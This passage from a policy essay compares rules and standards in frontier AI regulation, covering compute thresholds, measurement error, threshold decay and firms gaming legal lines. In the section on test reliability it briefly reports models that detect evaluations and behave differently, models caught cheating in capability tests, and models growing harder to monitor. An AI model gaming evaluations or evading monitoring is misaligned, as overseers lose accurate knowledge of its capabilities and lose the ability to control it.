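The EU's AI Act has a similar structure, but its compute threshold creates a presumption that can be overturned. When a model's training exceeds 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, the law presumes that the model has the high-impact capabilities associated with systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission but can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as its capabilities and how many businesses use it.

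A presumption of this kind is a rule with a standard as a fallback. Nearly everyone can rely on the number, and officials have to examine the circumstances only when somebody has a good reason to dispute the result. The presumption also limits the damage from a badly chosen number. The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent for individual models. The Under Secretary could raise the general thresholds but could not lower them or cover a single dangerous model that fell just below them.

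The extra flexibility removes some of the certainty that made the number attractive. A developer whose model used 9 × 10²⁴ operations can't be sure that the Commission will leave it alone. The companies that train the largest models know that the law covers them, so the uncertainty mostly affects developers near the threshold.

The main duties the Act then imposes, such as mitigating systemic risks and maintaining adequate cybersecurity, are standards. Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary. Companies that sign can use it to show that they meet their legal duties, and others must show this in some other way.

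Under this arrangement, a cautious company can treat the code almost as a rule, while a developer that finds a safer method the code doesn't mention can adopt that method and defend it. Under an ordinary rule, the developer would have to follow the prescribed method until somebody amended the law. But the Commission has to assess each alternative separately, so companies that depart from the code take up much more of its time.

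The code's safety chapter lists four kinds of risk that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, the developer defines measurable risk tiers, usually according to what the model can do, and explains which tiers would make the risk unacceptable. The developer must leave a safety margin and must not go ahead with a model whose risks it finds unacceptable.

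So the EU starts with a number in a statute, adds broad duties, explains them in a code and ends with thresholds that each company sets for itself. The developer therefore makes the first decision about how much danger the public will bear. Unlike a purely private policy, however, its threshold is subject to a statutory duty to mitigate systemic risk. The Commission can reject a lax threshold, require further safeguards and, if necessary, restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission needs enough expertise to explain why the company's threshold is wrong, so the EU's approach depends on the same assumption about regulators as Schuett and colleagues' plan.

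### Rules that developers write for themselves

American states have gone furthest in letting each company write its own rules. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Center Forward (2026), a policy organisation, describes its main parts as published risk assessments and safety disclosures, incident reporting, and protection for employees who report problems. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, including the thresholds it uses. The state can fine a company for breaking its own commitments, but the law gives the state no general power to rule that those commitments were too weak.

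New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027 and applies to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, according to *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Illinois passed a law based on the other two. According to Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Northern Public Radio, 2026), Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 as the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, and it furthers a push for the states to create a national framework in place of federal regulation. Illinois also requires an independent third party to audit each covered developer's safety practices every year. Edinger (2026) presents this as the law's chief requirement in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*.

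A published framework is a rule in Kaplow's sense, because its content is set before the company acts. An auditor can compare what the company promised with what it did, which is much easier than deciding whether the company was safe. A company that understands its model can also choose tests that suit the model, so legislators do not have to guess which tests will be right in two years.

This approach may also be a good way to prepare for better laws. If every large developer has to publish its thresholds and safeguards, a regulator can see which company has the strictest version of each and what it costs. Schuett and colleagues want rules to develop from experience, and the state laws require companies to record some of that experience. Illinois's audits could help show which promises companies find hard to keep.

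One weakness is that the company chooses how demanding its rules are. Another is that the penalty for breaking a promise gives it a reason to promise less. Suppose one company promises to run a named biological-weapons test on every version of its model and to stop any release that scores above 50 per cent, while another promises "appropriate testing". If both release a minor update without the test, the first has broken the law and the second can argue that it hasn't, which gives the first a reason to use vaguer wording the next year.

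Publicity somewhat discourages companies from weakening their frameworks. Customers, journalists and employees can see when a company does so, and California requires it to explain a significant change within 30 days. That may embarrass a company that lowers its standards alone, but it is less likely to help if several companies lower theirs together and all blame competition.

A government can also set a minimum. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would do this through regulations that apply to every large developer's framework, and would have to review those regulations at least once a year. If they specified the tests and how companies had to state their thresholds, "appropriate testing" would no longer be enough. The bill would also bar states from imposing new obligations on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. The summary from Trahan's office names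 the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind this clause targets. If the federal minimum were low, states could no longer set a higher one in those areas.

A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, which is not the law that Pritzker signed, deals with weak frameworks more directly. It would cover companies that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had at least $500 million in annual revenue. Like the state laws, it would require each company to publish a safety plan and follow it. But the plan would have to be one that would prevent "unreasonable catastrophic risk" if it worked. The company could not use or release a model that posed such a risk, even if it had followed the plan perfectly.

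That proposal uses almost the same definition of catastrophic risk as the FRONTIER Act and nearly the same coverage threshold, but it imposes a far stronger duty. It doesn't define "unreasonable", so companies would face the uncertainty that Calfee and Craswell describe. A court might well decide that a risk was unreasonable because a cheap filter would have removed most of it. An assessor applying the FRONTIER Act's test would have no reason to do the same. The company would still write the details, but it would know that somebody else could find them inadequate.

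### An arbitrary trigger and an empty duty

A sceptic can accept all this and still think that most laws combining rules and standards take the worst of both. On this view, the laws use a number that has little to do with danger to determine whom they cover, then impose a duty so vague, or left so completely to the company's discretion, that it forbids nothing. Such a law looks strict because it contains large figures and large fines, but it does not restrict a dangerous model.

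The complaint about the number is partly right. A great many models could fall between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, where Europe covers them and America would not, and nobody can point to a jump in danger at either figure. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds that countries and American states disagree about such definitions and scope even where they agree on the broad outline. It warns that these apparently small details have often held up legislation.

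An arbitrary threshold does much less harm when the consequences of crossing it are small. If a company that crosses 10²⁶ operations must only publish a report and tell the government about serious incidents, then wrongly including a harmless model creates some paperwork, whereas under a ban the same mistake could cost billions. Separate tiers are useful because they let a legislature set a low threshold for cheap duties and a higher one for expensive duties. The FRONTIER Act does this, although it uses company size for the upper tiers. Company size is a better guide to what a company can afford than to what its model can do, since a small, well-funded laboratory can build a model just as dangerous as a giant company's.

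A threshold can still leave out a dangerous model, but the legislature can reduce that error too. It can allow individual models to be designated, as Europe does, or it can apply the most basic duties to every company and use the compute threshold only for the costly ones. Under the second approach, a company whose models were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations would still have to take reasonable care, much as every British employer owes the general duty of safety and only some need a licence.

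The complaint about the duty is more serious, but it is true of only some laws. A hypothetical case shows which ones. A developer has filed every report on time and followed its published framework exactly, but it is about to release a model with a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe, without a safeguard that costs almost nothing.

California's SB 53 does not prohibit that release unless the company has misled the public or its own framework required the safeguard. Under the FRONTIER Act, the model may pass the test if its benefits are large enough. If it fails, the assessor must report the deficiency, but the Act lists no penalty for failing. The government can stop the release only if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk. In the EU, the Commission could decide that the company had not mitigated the risk adequately and require the safeguard. The unenacted Illinois proposal would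 make the release illegal if the risk was unreasonable.

A law that combines rules and standards can therefore impose a meaningful duty, but only if someone outside the company can find that it did too little. California's law gives outsiders almost no power to do so. Its supporters can fairly reply that the legislature meant it to be a transparency law. It gives the public information that nobody had to provide before, which is worth having even without a duty to be safe. But it would be a mistake to treat the law as a safety duty as well and conclude that the state no longer needs one.

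Legislators who want a stronger mixture can copy British nuclear regulators, who use an upper limit on risk and, below it, a duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. A coverage threshold would limit the cost of applying both by keeping the number of companies covered manageable. The developer's own framework would still be useful as a plan for meeting duties that someone else had set.

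This law would be more demanding than any of the American examples, and the upper limit would be the hardest part to write, whether legislators define it by harm or by capability. A legislature that can't yet write the limit could adopt the duty first and add the limit later, much as Schuett and colleagues suggest. In the meantime, it could use the benefit test to block models whose benefits don't justify their danger. Even with the test, the law would not limit the risk that remains from a model with enormous benefits once the developer has installed every practicable safeguard.

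## Can AI risk be measured well enough, and for long enough, to draw a line?

An upper limit on risk is hard to write because nobody can measure a model's danger directly, so regulators have to work from proxies. They can count the operations used in training, infer from that what the model can do, and then infer how much harm it might cause. A compute threshold depends on both inferences, and a capability threshold depends on the second. A limit on harm itself requires an estimate of harm based on much the same evidence. A duty to do what is reasonably practicable requires a similar estimate, because a developer can't weigh a safeguard's cost against the risk it removes without some idea of how large the risk is.

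### From compute to capability

Compute is easy to count and forecast, and data centre operators may also be able to verify it, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The report advises against using compute alone.

Compute is much harder to count without access to a developer's records. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, estimated the compute of some models from their benchmark scores. It checked the method on models whose compute it already knew, leaving each one out in turn, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Training the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below Europe's threshold of 10²⁵, but the method gave an estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁵. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 public models above the European threshold and another 22 that it thought were below it but couldn't rule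 out. A regulator that can demand training records avoids this problem, but journalists, researchers and rival companies can't demand them.

Even an exact count of operations is an unreliable guide to what a model can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives the example of GPT-5. OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than it used for GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 did better on a range of tests, including a test of PhD-level science questions.

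One reason is that developers now get more out of a model after its original training. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites the original training run as an example of a proxy that went wrong, because two other uses of computing have become more important. One is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and its successes shape further training. The other is "test-time compute", the computing a model uses while it works on an answer. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying, use a lot of it. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, reasoning models were as large an improvement on some benchmarks as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

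The FRONTIER Act would count reinforcement learning towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but not test-time compute. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of compute thresholds, found no regime that attaches a duty to test-time compute. A model's compute count under the Act would therefore be the same whether a customer gave it a minute or a week to plan a cyberattack.

A single total also doesn't show which abilities a model has. In September 2026, Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points on its general capabilities index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164. On software engineering alone, Fable led by 167 to 164. A regulator mainly worried about cyberattacks might care more about the software engineering scores.

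### Whether the tests can be trusted

Under a capability threshold, evaluators test the model itself instead of inferring what it can do from the compute used to train it. Their tests can still miss a lot. Ziosi and colleagues report that evaluators may give a model less computing power, fewer attempts and weaker tools than its eventual users will have.

The number of attempts alone can determine the result of an evaluation. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model completes a dangerous task in 2 per cent of independent attempts. An evaluator who lets it try five times has only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it succeed, and so could honestly report that the model can't do the task. An attacker who can let it try 100 times, and can recognise a success, has about an 87 per cent chance of getting one.

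A long run of tests without a failure does not rule out rare failures. If a model never fails in *n* independent trials, an evaluator can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 therefore takes roughly 30,000 trials without a failure, and below one in a million takes roughly three million. An evaluator can use a computer to put that many questions to a model, but nobody can run 30,000 laboratory studies with human volunteers. Ziosi and colleagues note that the more realistic tests are often slow and expensive.

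Results can also change with small differences in how evaluators phrase a prompt or set up the software. That makes it harder to write the kind of threshold the Berkeley researchers wanted, on which any two competent evaluators would agree. Ziosi and colleagues also cite studies suggesting that evaluators who see only a model's outputs find fewer risks than those with deeper access.

Some models can tell a test from real use. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of this ability, a model that recognises a test may behave well because of it, or may behave badly because it concludes that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. The error can go either way, so a regulator can't correct for it by adding a fixed amount to every score.

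Evaluators at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) have also caught models cheating in capability tests. They treat their count as a minimum because their monitor may miss some cheating. A model that passes by cheating scores higher than its skill at the task warrants, although the cheating may be worrying in itself.

These problems can arise even when the developer wants an honest answer. The tests are still useful because a dangerous result is usually better evidence than a reassuring one. If a model completes a hazardous task without cheating, evaluators know it has the ability, but if it fails, it may lack the ability or they may have failed to bring it out. A capability threshold is therefore more likely to miss dangerous models than to catch harmless ones, at least when the test closely resembles the real task.

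### From capability to harm

Inferring harm from capability involves more guesswork. Ziosi and colleagues say that companies' capability thresholds often ignore who might misuse a model. Safeguards are then hard to justify or match to the danger, because nobody has tied them to a particular accident or attack. Some harms, such as violations of fundamental rights, may not appear in test scores at all.

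Researchers are trying to fill the gap with methods from nuclear and aerospace safety. In one approach that Ziosi and colleagues describe, analysts divide an attack into steps and estimate how likely each step is to succeed without AI. They use benchmark scores to judge how much a model would help, then combine the results into an overall estimate. The method's developers have used it to build nine models of cybersecurity risk.

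Errors in the estimates for each step of an attack multiply. Suppose an attack has five steps and each estimate is typically off by a factor of three. If the errors are independent, the overall estimate will typically be off by a factor of about 12. If they are all in the same direction, it will be off by a factor of 243. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, by Berkeley researchers, acknowledges that estimates for rare catastrophes may produce a "very broad plausible range" instead of a clear line. For loss of control over an AI model, analysts have no relevant history on which to base an estimate.

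Many companies try to simplify the problem by estimating *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds to an existing level. European transport regulation has a similar principle, under which a new system must be at least as safe overall as the best existing one. Estimating marginal risk requires an agreed baseline, but Ziosi and colleagues found that AI developers use several. Some compare a model with human performance or an earlier state of the world, while others compare it with their own previous model or a competitor's.

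The choice of baseline can determine whether a model stays within a fixed risk threshold. Suppose that 5 per cent of novices can complete a hazardous laboratory task with a search engine, 15 per cent with the company's previous model, 17 per cent with a rival's model and 18 per cent with the new one. The new model adds 13 percentage points compared with the search engine, three compared with the previous model and one compared with the rival's. If the law forbids a rise of more than ten points, the company cannot release the model under the first baseline but can under the other two.

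A legislature can settle this by naming the baseline and its date. It can also require a safety margin, as Europe's code of practice does, to allow for weak testing, abilities a model gains after the test and safeguards that users bypass. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave the margin out. The code also allows estimates to be anything from a range of probabilities to a single word such as "moderate", and a regulator can tell little from a word about how wide the margin is.

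### A tenfold error

The example of the $50 million safeguard assumed everybody knew that it would cut the chance of a $10 billion disaster from 1 per cent to 0.6 per cent. Suppose instead that both probabilities may be ten times too high or too low. The safeguard's expected benefit, which was $40 million, could then be anywhere from $4 million to $400 million. The table compares a fixed limit of 0.5 per cent with a practicability duty that has a disproportion factor of 3.

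| True chance of disaster, before and after the safeguard | Fixed limit of 0.5 per cent | Benefit of the safeguard | Cost ÷ benefit | Practicability duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, then 0.06% | Release allowed either way | $4 million | 12.5 | Safeguard optional |
| 1%, then 0.6% | Release forbidden either way | $40 million | 1.25 | Safeguard compulsory |
| 10%, then 6% | Release forbidden either way | $400 million | 0.125 | Safeguard compulsory |

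A regulator working from the middle estimate would ban the model. If the true chance is 0.1 per cent, the ban would mistakenly deprive the public of all the model's benefits. A looser limit of 1 per cent would allow the release, which would be a much worse mistake if the true chance were 10 per cent.

The practicability duty gives no clear answer either. A developer that believes the low figure can refuse the safeguard even at a factor of 10, and one that believes either of the others must install it. More generally, if an estimate may be wrong by a factor of *k* in either direction, the duty is certain to require a safeguard only when

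*cost ≤ disproportion factor × estimated benefit ÷ k*

and is certain not to require it only when

*cost > disproportion factor × estimated benefit × k*

Here, any safeguard costing up to $12 million is compulsory whichever estimate is right, any costing more than $1.2 billion is optional, and the parties can argue about those in between. The fixed limit has a zone of doubt that is just as wide in proportion, since a model's risk is certain to be under 0.5 per cent only if the estimate is below 0.05 per cent, and certain to be over it only if the estimate is above 5 per cent. But an error under the limit decides whether the whole model is allowed, while an error under the duty decides whether a developer buys one safeguard. The worst outcome of overestimating the risk under the duty is therefore $50 million spent for a $4 million benefit.

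Averaging the possibilities makes the duty firmer. If the three rows are equally likely, the expected benefit is $148 million, nearly three times the safeguard's cost. Only the low estimate could excuse the developer. If the choice were between the low row and the high one, a factor of 3 would make the safeguard compulsory unless the developer was about 97 per cent certain that the low row was right. This uncertainty favours caution because an estimate that is ten times too low understates the harm by far more than one that is ten times too high overstates it. The weakness of this approach is that somebody has to assign the odds, and the developer will usually do it first.

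The middle estimate is 1 per cent, but the average of the three is 3.7 per cent. A statute that forbids "a risk above 1 per cent" without specifying which figure counts would be ambiguous, because the release would be allowed under the middle estimate but banned under the average.

A practicability duty works best where the decision hardly depends on the size of the risk. One such case is a safeguard that costs much less than even the lowest credible estimate of its benefit. If a filter costs $1 million and its benefit is at least $4 million on every credible estimate, a regulator can require it without deciding which estimate is right.

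In the other case, the developer only needs to rank safeguards. An error in estimating the chance of disaster changes the estimated value of every safeguard against that risk by the same proportion, so their order stays the same. It does change how far down the list the developer must go, as does an error in the value placed on extinction. The ranking may be wrong if it compares a safeguard against biological weapons with one against cyberattacks, because the two risk estimates could be wrong in opposite directions. It also assumes that developers know what share of the risk each safeguard removes, which they can test more easily than the risk itself, although not always well.

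### How long a line has to last

Even an accurate threshold may not stay accurate for long. In the earlier comparison of costs, a rule recovered its extra drafting cost after 13 decisions, or after 51 if it fitted the facts somewhat worse than a standard. At ten decisions a year, the rule must last 1.3 years to recover that cost in the first case and about five years in the second.

Better algorithms and data reduce the compute that developers need to reach a given level of capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of two to six each year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is a factor of ten, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between two and 50. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found factors from two to 400, with a median of about ten, but called its method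 "quite unreliable". *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute that worries about AI causing human extinction, calculates that the compute needed halves every two months.

The next table shows how much compute a developer would need to match a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today.

| Yearly reduction in compute needed | After 1.3 years | After 5 years |
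|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| 6 times | 1 × 10²⁵ | 1 × 10²² |
| 10 times | 5 × 10²⁴ | 1 × 10²¹ |

On Ho's best estimate, a model as capable as today's would fall below even the European compute threshold after a year. At the slowest rate, this would take more than three years. A compute threshold meant to mark a level of danger might therefore just about last for 13 decisions, but it has little chance of lasting for 51.

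Small developers may benefit less than these rates imply. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an estimate that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Adding innovations from other research brought the total to less than a hundredfold. Further experiments suggested that much of the rest appears only at large scale. According to Ho's account, replacing an older design with a Transformer made training 6.3 times more efficient at 10¹⁵ operations, but 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶.

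If that pattern holds, a company with little compute can't get the same efficiency gains as a company with a lot. But Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiment above 10¹⁸ operations and had to extrapolate to 10²³. Small developers can also save compute through distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 per cent of the original's capabilities using 3 per cent of its training compute. Developers can also fine-tune a finished model, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original compute.

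In practice a rule gets worse gradually. Suppose it saves $1.35 million per decision at first, as in the earlier example, but this saving shrinks by $0.5 million each year as the rule fits less well. At ten decisions a year, the rule recovers its extra $18 million cost after 2.4 years, shortly before it stops saving money at 2.7 years. If the saving shrinks by $0.6 million a year instead, the rule never recovers that cost. Small differences in how quickly a threshold becomes outdated can therefore determine whether it is worth having, and current estimates of that speed vary far more than these two figures do.

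### Which way the line should move

Supporters of compute thresholds agree that legislators must update them but disagree about whether to raise or lower them, often because they want the thresholds to serve different purposes. Toner and Fist, who summarised a series of policy workshops in 2023, distinguished two meanings of "frontier AI": the models at the current cutting edge, and any model above a certain level of risk.

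A compute threshold meant to mark a fixed level of risk has to fall as training becomes more efficient, as *The Closing Window* (2026) argues. The paper adds that no compute threshold would be workable if a developer could eventually train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics chip. But if the threshold is meant to pick out the most advanced models, it has to rise, because the compute used for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. Over two years, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would need to rise to about 2.5 × 10²⁷ to keep pace with the largest models, but fall to 10²⁴ to account for a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency.

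If a compute threshold stays fixed, the number of models above it is expected to rise quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the European threshold by the end of 2028, compared with the 33 that Epoch AI had found by mid-2025. The first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations in training was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about ten models above that level by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its less likely scenarios for 2027 ranged from ten to 80.

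The more models a rule covers, the easier it is to justify the work of writing it. On that projection, developers would have added about 20 models above 10²⁶ during 2026, enough for 13 decisions in eight months. But a growing share of these models will be well behind the leaders. Whether the law should cover them depends on whether capabilities that were once dangerous still are. Older models are less of a cyberattack risk if defenders have already used them to repair the weaknesses an attacker would exploit. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon may stay dangerous for much longer, because vaccines and detection systems take years to develop.

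Legislators could write a relative threshold that covers any model trained with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest one. Epoch AI's central projection is that only 11 such models will appear in 2030, so the workload would stay manageable. But developers would need to know how large their competitors' training runs were, so they would lose much of the clarity that makes a fixed number attractive. Models would also fall outside the law when somebody built a bigger one, without having become any safer.

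### Who moves it

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change the threshold through a delegated act, a regulation that it adopts without reopening the main law. Under Article 51, as reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, the Commission "shall" amend the threshold when necessary for it to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold and add other benchmarks and indicators.

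The European Commission has not yet changed the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and that experts including Bengio supported a revision. The Commission promised to brief member states that September. The following April, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, found that the Commission still had not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months. The European Commission's *Article 51*, in the version in force on 27 July 2026, still set the threshold at 10²⁵.

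"When necessary" is a standard with no deadline, so the power to update a rule quickly doesn't ensure that anyone will. Companies just above a threshold also have an obvious reason to lobby for raising it, whereas few people have a comparable interest in lowering it.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the bill before the US House of Representatives, the Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years, decide whether to raise them, and publish the reasons. The Under Secretary could not lower them. The thresholds would have to be set at the level that best captures the models and developers that pose catastrophic risk, taking account of gains in algorithmic and hardware efficiency. Those gains are the main reason to lower a compute threshold, but an official who concluded that 10²⁵ operations had become enough to build a catastrophic model would have to ask Congress to change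 the law.

The restriction stops an agency from extending its reach to companies that Congress never meant to regulate, and raising the monetary thresholds makes sense as prices rise. But the restriction also makes every increase hard to reverse, so a careful official might put off a justified one.

Even the timetable is slow compared with the pace of AI development. Any change would take effect at least 180 days after publication, so a threshold could be two and a half years old before a new one replaced it. In that time, at current rates, the largest training runs would grow about 56-fold, and a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency would cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about 300.

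A threshold that is cheap to revise doesn't have to stay accurate for as long. The $20 million in the earlier example paid for a whole code. If replacing one outdated number cost $2 million, the savings would cover that after two decisions, or after six if the rule fitted the facts somewhat badly. At ten decisions a year, the new number would have to stay accurate for only two to seven months. A legislature that expects a threshold to age quickly should therefore focus less on getting the first number right and more on how fast an official can change it. Frequent changes do burden developers, who may plan a training run under one threshold and finish it under another.

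### Whether "reasonable" goes out of date

A practicability duty contains no number to revise, and Britain has kept essentially the same wording since 1974. But people's understanding of what that wording requires goes out of date, because courts rely on old cases, regulators on published guidance, and companies on what everyone else in the industry does.

An accepted practice can become less effective while everyone still follows it. Epoch AI notes that AI models quickly reach the top of a benchmark, after which their scores no longer distinguish them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that frontier models are also becoming harder to oversee. A developer that kept using an old form of monitoring could still point out that its competitors did the same, and that might be enough to meet its duty where courts expect employers only to match average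 practice.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that wants a licence to assess models would have to explain how its methods will keep up with the technology, and the Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if those methods became obsolete. But developers would have to consider only "widely-accepted" practices, and by the time most companies accept a practice, the models it was designed for may be a generation old.

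Outdated industry practice is easier to challenge in law than an outdated number. Under a practicability duty, an inspector can argue that last year's monitoring is no longer good enough without waiting for a legislature to change the law. A developer that complies with a fixed threshold can't be breaking that rule until someone amends it. But an outdated number is easier to notice, because anyone can read 10²⁵ in the statute and compare it with the latest models. Outsiders may not know what companies usually do, and there is no date to show how old a practice is. Legislators could reduce this problem by letting a developer rely on common practice only if someone has recently tested that practice on models as capable as its own.

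## Do developers evade fixed lines more than they exploit vague duties?

Even an accurate, current and clear threshold may achieve little if developers arrange to finish just below it. A vague duty has no such line, but a developer can interpret it in its own favour. Researchers have good evidence on how companies behave near legal thresholds, though most of it comes from industries with far more companies than frontier AI. The evidence on vague duties is thinner, partly because there is no fixed line near which researchers can count companies.

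### Bunching below a threshold

Crossing a threshold brings in a whole set of duties at once. A developer that would otherwise have gone slightly over will therefore hold back if

*profit lost by stopping short < cost of the duties above the threshold*

Suppose a law applies to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, and complying costs $50 million (the figures here are invented). A developer that could earn an extra $30 million by using 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations would stay below the threshold. If complying cost only $5 million, it would train the bigger model and comply. A vague duty creates no such jump in costs, because slightly riskier conduct makes a penalty only slightly more likely.

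Economists detect the effect by plotting how many firms there are of each size, fitting a smooth curve to the sizes well away from the threshold, and checking whether the actual numbers near the threshold depart from that curve. An excess of firms just below the threshold, called *bunching*, suggests that the law has changed what firms do, or at least what they report.

The best-known example is in France, where many labour laws start to apply when a firm has 50 employees, including a duty to set up a works council, which represents the staff. Far more firms report 49 employees than 50. *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) estimates, using data on French firms from 1995 to 2007, that these laws burden firms as much as a 2.3 per cent tax on labour would. It puts the welfare loss at 3.4 per cent of GDP, or 1.3 per cent if wages could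 fall freely.

Those estimates assume that firms reporting 49 employees chose to stay small. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, found that many of them actually had 50 or more. The spike at 49 appears in tax returns, where a wrong headcount carries no penalty, but it disappeared when employees were counted from payroll records, where mistakes can bring heavy fines. The share of firms under-reporting their size rose from about 50 to about 70 per cent at the threshold. Firms with 50 employees were especially likely to leave out one, firms with 51 to leave out two, and so on, which is hard to explain as carelessness.

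The false headcount worked because outsiders usually had no other figure. A union looking for firms that ought to have a works council had to rely on the published headcount. The share of firms with a council jumped from about 25 to 60 per cent once the *declared* headcount passed 49. The false reporting also casts doubt on the estimate of 3.4 per cent of GDP, which assumes that firms above the threshold obey the law.

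An AI regulator that took developers' compute totals on trust would be in much the same position as the French unions. It could do better by checking the totals against records that companies have other reasons to keep accurately, such as cloud invoices and electricity bills. But it couldn't yet look for bunching just below the line, because there are so few large models that one may be there by chance.

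Firms can also respond by changing the product in a way that makes the problem worse. Japan's fuel-economy targets for cars fall in steps as weight rises, so a manufacturer can get an easier target by adding weight. Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, found cars bunched around the weights where the target drops. They estimated that manufacturers had added an average of 110 kilograms to 10 per cent of Japanese vehicles in response. Heavier cars burn more fuel and do more harm to the people they hit, and Ito and Sallee put the loss at roughly $1 billion a year.

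The manufacturers broke no law, and the steps had a reason behind them, since a single target would have been much harder for heavy cars to meet than for light ones. In Ito and Sallee's simulations, weight-based targets were more efficient than a flat one if manufacturers could not trade credits, although the added weight offset part of the gain. If an AI safety duty varies with some feature of the model or company, legislators should expect developers to change that feature. A threshold that counts training compute but not test-time compute, as the FRONTIER Act's does, gives a developer near the line a reason to train a little less and let the finished model work longer on each answer.

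### Passing the test and defeating its purpose

Volkswagen went further and left its cars' real emissions far above the limit. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company and its subsidiaries sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software that detected emissions tests. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during a test and weakened them afterwards. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage people's health. Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil settlements.

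The official test did not expose Volkswagen's fraud. According to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, a nonprofit group had commissioned researchers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from three European diesels on the road and in the laboratory. The results puzzled them, so they kept asking questions.

Volkswagen broke the rules rather than finding a gap in them, although the case is often used to show the weakness of fixed limits. American law already banned "defeat devices", so the offence was clear once somebody found the software.

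European fuel-economy ratings are a better example of lawful gaming, or something close to it. Reynaert and Sallee's *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (2019) compared official laboratory ratings with fuel-card records from more than 250,000 drivers in the Netherlands. Before 2007, when no European policy depended directly on the ratings, the gap between rated and on-road fuel consumption was small and fairly stable. Governments then began to tax and regulate cars by their ratings, and by the 2014 model year the gap averaged more than 50 per cent. About 65 per cent of the improvement in rated fuel economy did not occur on the road.

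European car manufacturers taped over the seams in the bodywork, over-inflated the tyres and removed the side mirrors of cars they submitted for testing. The test procedure did not expressly forbid this, and the manufacturers funded the laboratories that ran the tests. American rules were much more explicit about the test vehicle and procedure. So the European manufacturers were partly exploiting vagueness in the test, although the limit itself was precise. An AI law would invite the same behaviour if it set an exact score but left the developer to choose the prompts, tools and number of attempts, or if it let the developer pick and pay its own assessor.

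Customers may not object when a company games a rule. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, gaming a strict policy left car buyers better off, even when it fooled them, because it lowered prices by more than the misleading ratings cost them. Everybody else bore the harm. If an AI developer gamed a biological-weapons test, its customers would similarly get a useful model sooner, while strangers would bear most of the risk.

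### Chips designed to fit a limit

The AI industry's closest equivalent is Nvidia's response to export controls. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of chips that combined high processing performance with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, then introduced the A800 and H800, which kept most of the performance but had slower connections. This put them outside the limits, so Nvidia could legally sell them there.

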